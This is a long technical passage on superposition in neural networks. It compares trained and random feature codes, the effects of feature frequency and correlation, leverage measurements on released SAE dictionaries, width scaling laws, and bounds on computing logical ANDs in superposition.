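Guo and colleagues found that the theory predicts the number of represented features and the loss well, though it slightly overestimates the loss when all features are represented. They traced this overestimate using two restricted versions of the network. In the first, training could change the vectors' directions freely, but all the vectors had to have the same length. In the second, the directions stayed fixed at their random initial values, and training could adjust only a shared length and a shared bias.

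At widths where the original network represented every feature, the equal-length version had almost the same loss, lengths and biases as the original. Its mean squared overlap was at the Welch bound, so the trained directions formed a nearly tight frame. Compared with random directions, this arrangement reduces the variance of the interference by 10% at a width of 1,000, but by only 3.5% at a width of 350.

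Training also changed the shape of the interference distribution. At larger widths, large positive values became rarer than in a normal distribution with the same variance. Only these values produce false positives after the ReLU, so making them rarer lowers the loss. When Guo and colleagues put the measured distribution into their formula, the prediction matched the trained loss. The effect shrinks as the number of features per dimension grows, so, like other gains from arranging the feature vectors, it matters mainly when m is close to d.

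The version with frozen random directions is the most direct test of the random-code baseline. Its loss followed the same trend with width as the fully trained network's, with a similar bend. With only two well-chosen numbers, it reproduced most of the behaviour of a network that could adjust every direction. But neither restricted version could drop features, so neither could reproduce the split at small widths. The test also used identical features, so it couldn't show how a network treats features that differ in importance or frequency.

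### When some features are more frequent

Guo and colleagues next made the frequencies unequal by giving the feature ranked i a frequency proportional to i^(−ε). With 10,000 features and ε = 0.2, the most frequent feature is active about five times as often as the average one. Narrow networks were more likely to drop rare features, which were the last to be represented as the width grew. Greater inequality therefore raised the width needed to represent every feature but lowered the loss.

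The basic random-code theory doesn't explain the lower loss. In the theory's limiting form, the loss above the critical width depends only on the average frequency, because every represented feature gets an equal share of the dimensions. In trained networks, frequent features got a larger share. Guo and colleagues measured these shares with leverage scores, which are similar to feature capacities. They first scaled all the vectors to length 1, so the scores reflect only the vectors' directions.

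Frequent features had higher leverage scores and less interference, so they needed smaller negative biases and shorter vectors to compensate for those biases. Vector length can therefore be a misleading guide to how much room a feature has. In this experiment, the features with the most room had the shortest vectors. By contrast, in a single tight group of the kind Scherlis and colleagues describe, a feature's capacity is proportional to its squared length.

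A correction for small differences in frequency predicts the direction of all these changes but overestimates their size. The division into represented and dropped features also disappears when frequencies are very unequal. At ε = 2, vector lengths varied continuously from frequent to rare features even in narrow networks, so there was no clear critical width. Guo and colleagues found a well-defined transition only up to an ε of about 1.

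Unequal frequencies can help a layer store features more accurately. Suppose a layer of width 1,000 stores 10,000 features with 50 active on average, and the 500 most frequent account for half of this activity. The layer can give each of those 500 its own dimension and store the other 9,500 in the remaining 500 dimensions. The rare features then share half as many dimensions, but only half as many active features interfere with them. In a random code, the variance of the interference is 25/500, the same as the original 50/1,000. The frequent features can now be read exactly, with almost no loss of accuracy for the others.

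Separating the frequent features helps the rest whenever the frequent features account for a larger share of the activity than of the dimensions. A uniform random code can't gain this benefit because it assigns directions without regard to frequency.

### One packing ratio, several levels of accuracy

In the toy model, when there are many features per dimension, the difference in directions between a trained code and a random one matters less than which features get a vector, how long each vector is, and how large a bias each reading has. With identical features and enough width, a single length and a single bias are sufficient, and a random code with these two numbers tuned approximates the trained code well. When features differ in importance or frequency, training also has to set how much room each one gets, and a uniform code predicts the accuracy of any particular feature less well.

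The packing ratio m/d does not reflect these differences. In the example, the layer holds ten features per dimension whether or not it separates the frequent ones, but those features can be read exactly only if they are separated. Accuracy can also vary among features that have the same amount of room. If the formula for the unexplained share holds for each feature separately, a feature active in 1 of 10,000 inputs has twice the unexplained share of a feature active in 1 of 100, because it needs a more negative bias.

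Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the features whose unexplained share of variance is within a stated tolerance, then dividing that count by the width. In the layer with separated features, with the strengths from Guo and colleagues' experiments, the unexplained share is zero for the 500 frequent features and about 15% for the other 9,500. The layer therefore stores ten features per dimension at a tolerance of 20%, but only one for every two dimensions at a tolerance of 10%.

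## Correlated features and interference that helps

The signal-to-noise bound treats interference as noise with a mean of zero, but this can fail once training has fitted the directions to the data. On inputs where feature i is active, the average interference on its reading is

Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) · E[fⱼ | fᵢ = 1]

where the sum runs over the other features and E[fⱼ | fᵢ = 1] is the average value of feature j on those inputs. If a network gives positive overlaps to features that often occur together, this sum is positive. "December" then raises the reading of "Christmas" when both are present, and "Christmas" does the same for "December".

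An overlap between two features therefore matters only to the extent that inputs activate both. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines the effective interference between two features as the product of the overlap of their directions, the share of inputs in which both are active, and the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Effective interference is zero for features that never occur together, even if their directions overlap heavily.

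### Two features, four arrangements

Suppose two yes-or-no features are each active in 10% of inputs, and the network reads each one along its own direction, with a ReLU and no bias. With two dimensions and vectors of length 1, perpendicular directions read both features exactly, so overlap is useful only when dimensions are scarce. To model scarcity, let each vector have a squared length of 1/2, so that the squared lengths add up to 1, as if the two features shared one dimension. The reading of feature 1 is then ½f₁ + ½cos(φ)f₂, where φ is the angle between the directions.

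The table gives the squared error summed over both features. In the "often together" column, each feature is active in 80% of the inputs that contain the other.

| Directions | Error when both are active | Error when one is active | Average, often together | Average, never together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Random angle in a plane | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.073 | 0.063 |
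| Aligned | 0 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Opposite | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.170 | 0.050 |

When both features are active, each aligned vector contributes 1/2 to both readings, so both equal 1. When only one is active, both readings are 1/2 and don't identify which feature is present. If p is the frequency of each feature and q is the chance that the second is active given the first, the average error is p(1 − q) for aligned directions and p/2 for perpendicular ones. Aligning the pair therefore gives a lower error when q exceeds 1/2. Random directions have the highest error in a plane, but in a wide layer they are nearly perpendicular and their error would be close to 0.05.

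Elhage and colleagues found a similar ordering in their toy networks. The networks kept correlated features perpendicular when there was room, placed them side by side when there was less, and merged each pair into a single direction for their sum when there was less still. The paired features always switched on together but had independent strengths, so merging them lost the individual strengths. Words that are simply present or absent don't vary in strength, so merging them loses less information.

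### Features that never occur together

The last row of the table shows the opposite case. Two features that never occur together can point in opposite directions along a single line, which gives the same error as perpendicular directions but uses one dimension instead of two. With opposed vectors of length 1, each feature loses a share q/(1 − p) of its variance. That share is p/(1 − p) for independent features, as before, zero for mutually exclusive ones, and 89% for the pair in the "often together" column.

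Larger groups can share space too. Ivanov and colleagues give an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails lie at opposite ends of a line perpendicular to it. If at most one feature from each game is active, a ReLU readout recovers all five exactly. With a bias, even twelve mutually exclusive yes-or-no features fit on a circle in two dimensions. Neighbours then overlap by 0.87, so the readout has to subtract 0.87 and multiply the remaining 0.13 by about 7.5. This scaling also multiplies any interference from outside the group by 7.5, so packing features this tightly helps little in a crowded layer.

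Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental sharing, in which unrelated features can overlap because they rarely occur together, from structural sharing, in which related features occupy a common subspace because their relationships matter. Geometry alone may not be enough to tell which kind a network has learned.

### An autoencoder trained on text

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues built a task from the WikiText-103 corpus to study realistic correlations among known features. They took the corpus's 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out common function words, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million training inputs, each a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, which they trained the ReLU toy model to compress and rebuild.

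Without the ReLU, the best solution is principal component analysis, which keeps the d directions along which the data vary most. The squared lengths of the feature vectors then add up to d. If d components describe the data completely, the interference on feature i is exactly (1 − |wᵢ|²)fᵢ, which is the part of the signal that the feature's own short vector leaves out. The aligned pair in the table is the smallest example, since one component describes two words that always appear together.

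This also explains why weight decay, a training penalty on squared weights, encourages such solutions. Reading every feature separately requires vectors with lengths close to 1, so their total squared length is about m. A projection onto d components has a total squared length of only d, which is a tenth as much for 10,000 words and a width of 1,000.

A small experiment with 12 artificial features, correlated cyclically like the months, shows how the solution changes with width. At widths below six, the ReLU network placed the features on a circle, as the linear network did. From six to ten, it arranged them in opposed pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative interference. At twelve, every feature had its own dimension.

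The text networks followed the same trend. At a width of 200, words formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were fainter at 800 but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Word frequency also mattered. As the width grew, the vectors for the months became nearly perpendicular, while those for the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. A two-layer transformer trained to list the words in its input so far also developed clusters and arranged the months in a circle.

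### How the ReLU prevents false positives

If "December" raises the reading of "Christmas", it also does so in passages that never mention Christmas. A negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove this unwanted increase. For example, if the two words have vectors of length 1 with an overlap of 0.3, and each reading has a bias of −0.3, then "December" alone at strength 1 gives a "Christmas" reading of 0.

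The reading of "Christmas" is 1 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1 when both words are present, 0.7 when only "Christmas" is present, and zero when only "December" is present. Perpendicular vectors with the same bias would give 0.7 in both passages that contain "Christmas", so the overlap offsets the bias, but only in the usual context, where "December" is also present. The overlap also leaves no margin for error when "December" appears without "Christmas", since any further positive interference produces a false positive.

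The arrangement of features in the trained network also limits false positives. The "Christmas" feature points towards the winter months and away from the other months, so when a passage mentions every month, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

### The measured gains

Context helped most clearly with words too rare to get much capacity of their own. The network recovered almost nothing when an input contained only "Beatles" or only a band member's surname, but it explained more than half of the variance of these words on real passages. Context improved the recovery of "Beatles" in 81% of the validation passages that contained it, and the figure for "Christmas" was the same.

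The months were readable even without the ReLU. A linear readout explained 98% of their variance, although no two of their directions were perpendicular.

Prieto and colleagues also sorted the words in a network of width 800, using a threshold of 0.5. They found 522 words, the most frequent ones, in linear superposition and another 4,073 in nonlinear superposition, for a total of 5.7 words per dimension at a very loose tolerance. The linear group is smaller than the width, so these words could almost have had a dimension each, and their readability doesn't show that helpful interference let the network represent more than one feature per dimension. Measuring how many of the 4,595 words depend on correlation would require a second network trained on inputs with the same word frequencies but shuffled co-occurrences.

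A word's meaningful position is also weak evidence that the network has stored the word. Words with less than 30% of their variance explained still formed sensible clusters, with separate groups within science for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The network had learned which words tend to occur together before it could reliably identify which of them was present.

Costa and Tolooshams found related effects in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each dictionary had 16,384 directions, with 40 active at a time. During training, the total squared overlap in the dictionary rose while squared effective interference fell from its peak, so the overlap was moving to pairs that seldom interfered. In SAEs that used the same unit vectors for encoding and decoding and had no bias, directions that were often active together became nearly perpendicular. Adding a bias, letting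 the encoder's vectors vary in length, or separating the encoder from the decoder allowed these pairs to keep positive overlaps.

With separate encoders, the absolute values of the interactions between directions summed to 40–50% of the reconstruction's squared length. After positive and negative interactions cancelled, the total was 15–25%. Costa and Tolooshams call the positive interactions constructive, but note that the term refers only to the sign and doesn't imply a smaller error.

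### Christmas in July

A random code represents all combinations of the same number of features equally well, while a code fitted to the usual combinations does worse on the others. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", which a reader has to recover without the features that usually accompany Christmas, and argues that reasoning about new combinations may depend on such cases.

The text network reads some words poorly without their usual context. Its reading of "Christmas" alone was 0.2, when the correct value was 1. Weather terms such as "barometric" improved its reading of the pressure unit "mbar" in every validation passage that contained the unit, but the network couldn't recover "mbar" at all in an unusual context. Presumably, once context supplies most of a word's reading, lengthening the word's own vector does little to reduce the training loss.

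In the table's rough comparison, aligned directions cut the average error from 0.05 to 0.02 when the features usually occur together, but double the error on inputs that contain only one of them. A layer full of aligned pairs would handle ordinary inputs with half as many directions, but its activations wouldn't show which member of a pair was present alone. Because alignment lowers capacity for arbitrary combinations of features, the random-code bound may overestimate a trained network's capacity for them, even if the network exceeds the bound on ordinary text.

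### Similar hypervectors

VSA designers have made a comparable trade since the field's early years. In *Holographic Reduced Representations*, Plate (1995) built the vector for a person, Mark, by adding random vectors for "being" and "person" to a third that was unique to him. The vectors for other people shared the first two parts. In a simulation with 512 dimensions, the vectors for Mark and John had a similarity of 0.78, while those for John and a fish had almost none.

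Plate then encoded "Mark ate the fish" and extracted the eater. Mark scored 0.62 and John 0.47, so the answer was correct by a small margin. Only the unique part of each vector distinguishes Mark from John, and it makes up a third of the vector's squared length, so telling them apart takes roughly three times the width that independent vectors would need. Plate calculated a success probability of at least 0.996 with three other people in the codebook, and 0.984 with a hundred. In return, a wrong answer is likely to be another person rather than a fish.

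Numbers are a second case. Kleyko and colleagues describe schemes that start from one random hypervector and flip a few more components for each step up a scale, so that nearby values have similar vectors. A quantity has only one value at a time, so a code designed only to save space could put neighbouring values in opposite directions. Designers give them similar vectors instead because mistaking 7 for 8 usually does little harm.

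The contrast is therefore between trained networks and independent random codes, not VSAs in general. *TANSAR* (2026) warns that the usual capacity estimate for a memory that stores pairs of vectors in a matrix, about 250,000 pairs at a width of 2,048, assumes the vectors are independent and doesn't carry over to correlated ones.

### Putting effective dimension into the baseline

The random-code bound depends on m and k, but neither describes how predictable the combinations of active features are. Prieto and colleagues showed that this matters by enlarging the block of text behind each input. Larger blocks contained more active words, so they should require more width under the random-code bound. But the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell, and a linear readout could reproduce more of the network's output.

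A better baseline would separate what features share from what is particular to each input. Let r be the number of components that carry the shared patterns, and let k′ be the number of surprises in a typical input, meaning active features that the shared patterns don't predict and expected features that are missing. If the surprises behave like independent features, the necessary width is roughly

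d ≈ r + 8k′ ln m

For m = 1,000,000 features with k = 100 active, the original bound gives a width of about 11,000. If r = 300 components predict all but k′ = 25 features per input, the revised estimate is about 3,100. With independent features, r is zero and k′ equals k, which restores the original bound. If r components describe the data completely, k′ is zero and the width is r, however large m and k are.

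This is a rule of thumb. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete mathematical account of when a network uses helpful interference and when it filters interference out. Common features dominate any count of components based on variance, so the components that explain 95% of the variance can leave out thousands of rare features. The count also overstates how many dimensions mutually exclusive features need. Twelve such features have eleven components, but a nonlinear readout can recover them from two dimensions.

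Effective dimension can also be low for reasons unrelated to co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction between pairs of US cities. The pairs were drawn from 1,000 cities, with no correlations between the cities in a pair. The network learned the cities' coordinates, and when the researchers removed everything outside the subspace that held them, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. Counting each city as a separate feature would suggest dense packing, even though the network mostly needed two numbers per city.

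The original k still applies to arbitrary combinations, because they can't be predicted from shared patterns. Researchers can't yet measure r or k′ directly for typical inputs to a language model without a list of the model's features.

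## Trained language models compared with random controls

Researchers can't test the random-code bound directly on a language model without a list of its features. But they can take a set of directions from the model, draw the same number of random directions of the same dimension, and compute the same statistic on both sets. The random set serves as a matched control, so any difference must come from something other than the number of directions or their dimension. Such controls matter because random codes already have nearly the lowest possible average interference when there are many features per dimension, so low interference in a trained model isn't evidence that training arranged the directions well.

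### Leverage

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied this method to 40 matrices from released models and sparse autoencoders. They used the best linear readout each code allows, rather than reading each feature along its own direction. For feature i, this readout is the probe g that responds to wᵢ with exactly 1 and minimizes the sum of squared responses to the other features.

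If the columns of W are the directions, the sum of squared responses to all the features is gᵀWWᵀg. Its minimum, subject to g·wᵢ = 1, is 1/hᵢ, where

hᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ

is the leverage of feature i. Feature i itself contributes 1 to the sum, so the lowest possible interference is 1/hᵢ − 1.

A feature's leverage is the squared length of its vector after we stretch and squeeze the space until the feature directions cover every dimension equally. Each leverage lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means the feature has a dimension to itself. The leverages add up to d, so they divide the d dimensions among the features much as feature capacities do.

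With 16 features per dimension, the average leverage is 1/16. If every feature has this leverage, the interference on each is 15. If half have a leverage of 1/12 and half 1/24, the average leverage is still 1/16, but the interference is 11 for the first half and 23 for the second, which averages 17. Uneven leverage always raises the average interference, because taking a little leverage from a low-leverage feature increases its interference more than giving the same amount to a high-leverage feature reduces it.

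Borobia and colleagues divide the average interference by the lowest value that the Welch bound allows, which gives

R = d/(m(m − d)) · (Σ 1/hᵢ − m)

In the example, R is 17/15, or about 1.13. R equals 1 exactly when every feature has the same leverage, so it measures only how evenly the code divides its dimensions.

Random codes pass this test almost perfectly. Borobia and colleagues drew one for each of seven shapes, with between 4.5 and 85.3 features per dimension, and R ranged from 1.0000 to 1.0005. This is partly due to the readout. In a random code with 2,048 features in 128 dimensions, reading each feature along its own direction gives interference about 6.6% above the Welch bound, and the best linear readout reduces this excess to 0.1%.

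A code can get a perfect score even when some of its features are indistinguishable. Borobia and colleagues give the example of a code that repeats the same d perpendicular directions several times. Every feature has a leverage of d/m, so R is 1, but no readout can distinguish a feature from its copies.

The ratio R is also insensitive to some problems that would seriously affect a simpler readout. For example, we saw that a small component shared by all directions can add 0.5 to every reading when the readout uses the features' own directions. The best linear readout avoids that component by using about one fewer dimension, so R hardly changes.

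### Forty released matrices

Of the 40 matrices, 24 are SAE dictionaries and 16 are down-projections from LFM2.5-350M, a small language model that combines convolution with attention. A down-projection writes the outputs of a layer's neurons back into the model's running vector, so each column is the direction that one neuron writes.

Borobia and colleagues scaled every column to length 1 before measuring anything. Without this step, shrinking a few columns of a random code would raise its ratio by more than the excess they found in any released matrix.

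| Matrices | Width | Features per dimension | R | R for random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 SAEs on Qwen models | 2,048 or 4,096 | 16 | 1.0055–1.2018 | 1.0000–1.0001 |
| 3 SAEs on Pythia-160M | 768 | 5.3–85.3 | 1.0674–1.0749 | 1.0000–1.0005 |
| 10 SAEs on SmolLM2-135M | 576 | 64 | 1.0105–1.1351 | 1.0001 |
| 16 down-projections from LFM2.5-350M | 1,024 | 4.5 | 1.0083 and above | at most 1.0005 |

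All 40 trained codes had a higher ratio than the random code of the same shape. Training therefore produced codes with more interference than random ones, at least when every pair of features counts equally and the readout is linear.

The excess is modest on average. The highest ratio, 1.2018, comes from the middle of Qwen3-8B, where the dictionary has 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions. A random code with as many directions would have the same average interference at a width of about 3,440. Ignoring the learned arrangement when estimating average interference therefore misjudges the effective width by about 16% in the worst of the 40 cases.

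However, an average does not show how much individual features differ. In the example above, R was only 1.13, but half of the features had about twice as much interference as the rest. The standard deviation of leverage in that example was a third of the mean, which is typical of the released dictionaries. Across all 40 matrices, it ranged from 9% to 47% of the mean, compared with 0.5% to 2% for the random codes.

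R varied more with the layer than with the size of the dictionary. In all three Qwen models, R was highest at a middle layer and lowest at the deepest layer measured. In Qwen3-8B, for example, it fell from 1.2018 at layer 17 to 1.0178 at layer 30. SmolLM2 and LFM2.5 didn't show this pattern. On one layer of Pythia-160M, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries left R near 1.07, while the standard deviation of leverage rose from 28% to 47% of the mean. The standard deviation can rise while R barely changes because R depends mostly on the features with the least leverage, and the standard deviation also reflects those with the most.

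### Guaranteed failures

Low leverage also limits how many features can be active before a linear readout with a threshold must fail on some input. If feature i has low leverage, the other features' directions can reproduce its direction wᵢ with small coefficients. A weighted average of input vectors that contain the feature can then equal a weighted average of input vectors that don't. No linear readout with a threshold can classify all of those inputs correctly, because the shared average would have to fall on both sides of the threshold.

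Borobia and colleagues prove that, for a feature with a leverage of at most 1/2, this must happen for inputs with up to k active features once

k ≥ 1 + √((m − 1)hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ))

In all 40 released matrices, the feature with the least leverage reaches this point 4 to 40 active features earlier than in the matched random code. The failures become certain at 13 to 45 active features.

Borobia and colleagues' theorem gives a condition that guarantees failure, but a code can fail well before meeting it. The theorem therefore doesn't support their description of the random code as "still safe" at levels where a released dictionary has already failed. The comparison also doesn't independently confirm the higher ratios, because both come from the same leverages.

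A code that must fail on some inputs can still work well on most. At a width of 2,048 with 32,768 features, even a code with perfectly uniform leverage must fail on some input by the time 48 features are active. The Qwen SAEs of that shape use 50 active features. But if 50 randomly chosen yes-or-no features are active in a random code of this size, a simple readout with a threshold of 0.65 makes about one mistake across all 32,768 readings. The early failures in the released dictionaries involve exceptional combinations of features, and nobody has measured how often real text produces them.

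### Dictionaries from a randomly initialised model

SAE training might produce uneven leverage on any data, in which case the excess would not be evidence about language models. Comparison with a random code can't rule this out, because a random code isn't trained.

EleutherAI released SAEs that provide a better control. It trained one set on SmolLM2-135M and another on a copy of the model with random weights, using the same text, ten layers and training recipe for both. The dictionaries from the random copy had ratios between 1.0038 and 1.0065, close to the value for random directions. The dictionary from the trained model had a higher ratio in every layer.

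Fitting an SAE therefore isn't enough to produce the excess, which must depend on something in the trained model's activations. The evidence comes from a single pair of models, but the result is consistent across ten layers, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

We can't tell from the comparison which property of the activations is responsible. A simple possibility is that they vary much more along a few axes than along the others, and that the dictionary follows this shape. Suppose we draw random vectors from a distribution stretched along one axis, so that the axis accounts for about 16% of their squared length on average, and scale them to length 1. R is then about 1.05, similar to the values for many of the released dictionaries, although the code contains no other structure. A random code with the same overall shape as the learned dictionary would test this explanation, but Borobia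 and colleagues didn't include one.

A dictionary may also differ from the model's own features. It can contain dead entries, which the SAE never uses but still reduce the leverage of the others, so two SAEs that behave identically can have different ratios. The down-projections avoid this problem because they are part of the model, and they too have more interference than random codes. But each of their columns corresponds to a neuron, which may not represent a feature.

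### Width and loss

While Borobia and colleagues compared codes at a fixed width, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined what happens as the width grows. They began with the ReLU toy model and used weight decay to control how many features it stored. Positive decay shrinks the vectors, so the network stores only about d features, which they call weak superposition. Negative decay pushes every vector towards length 1, so the network stores nearly all the features, which they call strong superposition.

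The loss in weak superposition comes from dropped features. If the feature ranked i has a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the total frequency of features beyond the first d falls as d^(−(α−1)). The loss follows the same power law, so its exponent depends on the data.

In strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. An active feature changes another feature's reading by roughly their overlap. The squared error is therefore proportional to the squared overlap, which averages about 1/d in random codes and in large tight frames, so the loss should fall as 1/d whatever the exact feature frequencies.

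Liu and colleagues trained networks with 10,240 features at widths from 8 to 1,024, using feature frequencies that fell exponentially, linearly or as a power law, i^(−1.2). In strong superposition, the loss fell as a power of the width, with an exponent of 1.01 for the exponential frequencies, 0.89 for the linear ones and 1.0 for the power law. The theory of weak superposition predicts an exponent of only 0.2 for the power-law frequencies.

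The law fails when a few features are much more frequent than the rest. As α rises above about 1.5, the exponent exceeds 1 and approaches 2(α − 1). Frequent features then have much smaller overlaps than rare ones, so the average overlap no longer determines the loss.

Vectors longer than 1, which mostly belonged to the more frequent features, had a mean squared overlap of about 1/d, matching the random value. But for most frequency distributions, their squared overlaps varied less than those of random vectors, as in an equiangular tight frame. The number of these vectors was also near d²/2, roughly the maximum for such a frame.

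### Token vectors in language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They used tokens as features. Tokens are the words and word fragments that make up a model's input and output. A model's final matrix, the language-model head, has one vector for each token, and the inner product of that vector with the last layer's output is the token's score.

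A typical vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens, while the models have at most several thousand dimensions. None of the token vectors had a length near zero, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the models are in strong superposition. The mean squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as 1/d, but the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

This overlap is a different measure from leverage. The squared overlap, averaged over all pairs, is one divided by the effective number of dimensions that the vectors cover. If it is close to 1/d, the vectors spread over most of the available dimensions, but we can't tell from it which tokens are near each other. Suppose that each token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has an overlap of 0.3 with ten related tokens. At a width of 4,096, that is about 19 times a typical random overlap, yet these pairs raise the mean squared overlap by only 7%. A head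 could therefore place many tokens near others with related meanings and still have a mean squared overlap close to that of random vectors.

To connect overlaps with loss, Liu and colleagues considered a model whose last layer outputs exactly the direction of the correct token. Its remaining error arises because that direction overlaps with those of other tokens, giving them nonzero scores. They expanded the usual language-modelling loss for small overlaps and found that the main term that depends on the width d is proportional to the squared overlap. This predicts that any part of the loss limited by the representation scales as 1/d.

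They tested the prediction by evaluating the models on four text collections and fitting

L = C/d^β + L₀

where C and β are the same for all the data, and L₀ is a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The constants allow for uncertainty in language that no model can remove. The fitted β was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are slightly below 1 but close to it.

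Token frequencies make this result harder to explain by weak superposition. They fall with rank i roughly as i^(−α), with a measured α close to 1. With 50,000 tokens, increasing the width from 1,000 to 4,000 would therefore reduce the share of text covered by dropped tokens only from about 36% to 23%, whereas a 1/d law would cut the loss to a quarter. This argument assumes that tokens are the relevant features. If a model's actual features had frequencies that fell as i^(−2), a network that dropped the rarer ones would also have a loss proportional to 1/d.

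### Other causes of a 1/d law

Other mechanisms can produce the same law without superposition. Liu and colleagues cite a model in which many parameters perform the same task with independent errors, so the squared error of their averaged output falls as 1/d. They also cite a derivation of a 1/d term for networks that grow while the amount of training data stays fixed. They argue that the averaging model applies to networks with more parameters than they need, and so may be less relevant to language models.

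Depth further complicates the fit, because larger language models are usually deeper as well as wider. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) separate the two effects by writing the loss as the sum of a training-time term, a width term proportional to 1/d, a depth term inversely proportional to the number of layers, and a constant. They attribute the width term to superposition and the depth term to layers averaging out one another's errors. If depth grows in proportion to width, both terms fall as 1/d, and a fit against width alone would give an exponent of 1 regardless of how much each term contributes to the loss.

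The formula fits the Pythia and Chinchilla models well, but Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients. The good fit therefore shows only that the data are compatible with a 1/d law. For Pythia, they estimated the width coefficient, the depth coefficient and the constant from six models, and they acknowledge that this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the training-time term.

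Liu and colleagues also discuss the mainstream explanation, which is that models learn frequent patterns first and that power laws in the data cause power laws in the loss. Such theories usually make the exponent depend on the data, so an exponent near 1 across many kinds of text would be evidence against them. However, Liu and colleagues assumed a common exponent for all four text collections in their fits, so whether the exponent depends on the data remains largely untested.

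Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the language-model head but don't establish what causes the whole network's loss to scale. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics. This could distinguish superposition from averaging, because only interference should depend on how often features occur and how their directions overlap.

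Even if superposition causes the law, a 1/d loss isn't evidence that the feature directions are well arranged. In toy experiments by Guo and colleagues, loss followed the same trend with width in networks with frozen random directions as in fully trained ones. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also used a fixed random code, in a network that learned to rescale 1,024 features. Width again limited the final loss, which was lower in wider networks.

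The law also doesn't show how many features a model stores. In the theory of Guo and colleagues, the loss above the critical width is roughly proportional to (k²/d)·ln(m/k) for features of equal frequency. With k = 50 active features, increasing the number of stored features m from a million to a billion raises the coefficient by about 70% and leaves the exponent unchanged. Other influences on the coefficient are unknown, so the fitted curve isn't enough to tell these two counts apart.

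### When uneven leverage is useful

Mean squared overlap depends on how evenly a code covers the dimensions, while R depends on how evenly it divides them among the features. A trained code can have an average overlap close to that of a random code even when its leverages differ widely, so token vectors with overlaps near 1/d are consistent with dictionaries with ratios above 1.

A ratio higher than random would be a defect if all features were equally frequent, equally important and independent. Language doesn't meet these conditions, and the previous two sections showed how a network can benefit from treating features differently.

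R can be misleading, as the earlier layer shows. That layer gave its 500 most frequent features a dimension each and packed the other 9,500 into the remaining 500 dimensions. The frequent features have a leverage of 1 and the rest have 1/19, so R is 1.9, far higher than for any of the released matrices, even though the separation made the layer more accurate than a random code. R includes the larger overlaps among the rare features but does not account for the reduced activity in their dimensions.

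Correlation can have a similar effect, because R also counts harmless and helpful overlaps between correlated features as interference.

Borobia and colleagues prove that the average squared error of a linear readout depends on the strengths of the features and how often each pair occurs together, as well as on the code. A fairer comparison with random codes would therefore weight each overlap by the activity of the features involved, which requires recording the model's activations in addition to reading its weights.

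Activations could also show whether the uneven leverage in released dictionaries serves a purpose. If dictionaries follow the toy model of Guo and colleagues, entries that are active more often should have more leverage. If leverage is unrelated to frequency or importance, the excess unevenness is more likely to come from dead entries, a few dominant axes in the activations, or other quirks of the dictionary.

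## Storing features compared with computing on them

The capacity figures so far are for a vector that only stores features. A network layer also has to produce features that were not in its input. If a language model stores "first name Marie" and "surname Curie", it may need a third feature, for the physicist, that is active only when the other two are. Logical ANDs like this are the standard test case for computing in superposition. A single ReLU neuron can compute one exactly, because ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. It is harder to compute more ANDs than there are neurons.

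### Counting the settings of the weights

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved the first lower bound on the size of a network that computes in superposition. The bound applies to a single architecture that must be able to compute any list of M ANDs, with only the weights changing between lists.

The same M ANDs can appear in M! different orders. Each order is a different function and needs its own weights, so the weights must have at least M! possible settings, which takes log₂(M!) bits, or about M log₂(M/e). This bound holds for any architecture. To see why, suppose we send a message by choosing an order and transmitting the matching weights. The receiver runs the network on every input, works out the order and recovers the message. If the weights took fewer bits than the message, this scheme would compress every possible message, which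 is impossible.

A network with d neurons per layer, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight has on the order of d² bits in its weights. Computing M features therefore takes at least order √(M log M) neurons, so d neurons can compute at most order d²/log d features.

For example, one block of a language model with width 4,096 and 16,384 neurons has about 134 million weights in the two matrices leading into and out of the neurons. At 8 bits per weight, these matrices can specify at most about 45 million ANDs in a given order. A random code of the same width can store a billion features almost without error when 25 are active. The gap also widens as the number of features grows. In the earlier example, storing a thousand times as many features took about 60% more dimensions, but going from a million computed features to a billion takes nearly 40 times as many neurons.

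Allowing mistakes does not lower the bound by much. Adler and Shavit use M test inputs, each of which activates exactly the two features of one AND. On a broader set of inputs, most of the ANDs would be false, and a network that always output zero would score well. They keep only orders that differ from one another on a large share of the test inputs, so the receiver can still identify the right order when the network makes errors. A network that is wrong on a quarter of the inputs still needs about half as many bits as one that makes no mistakes.

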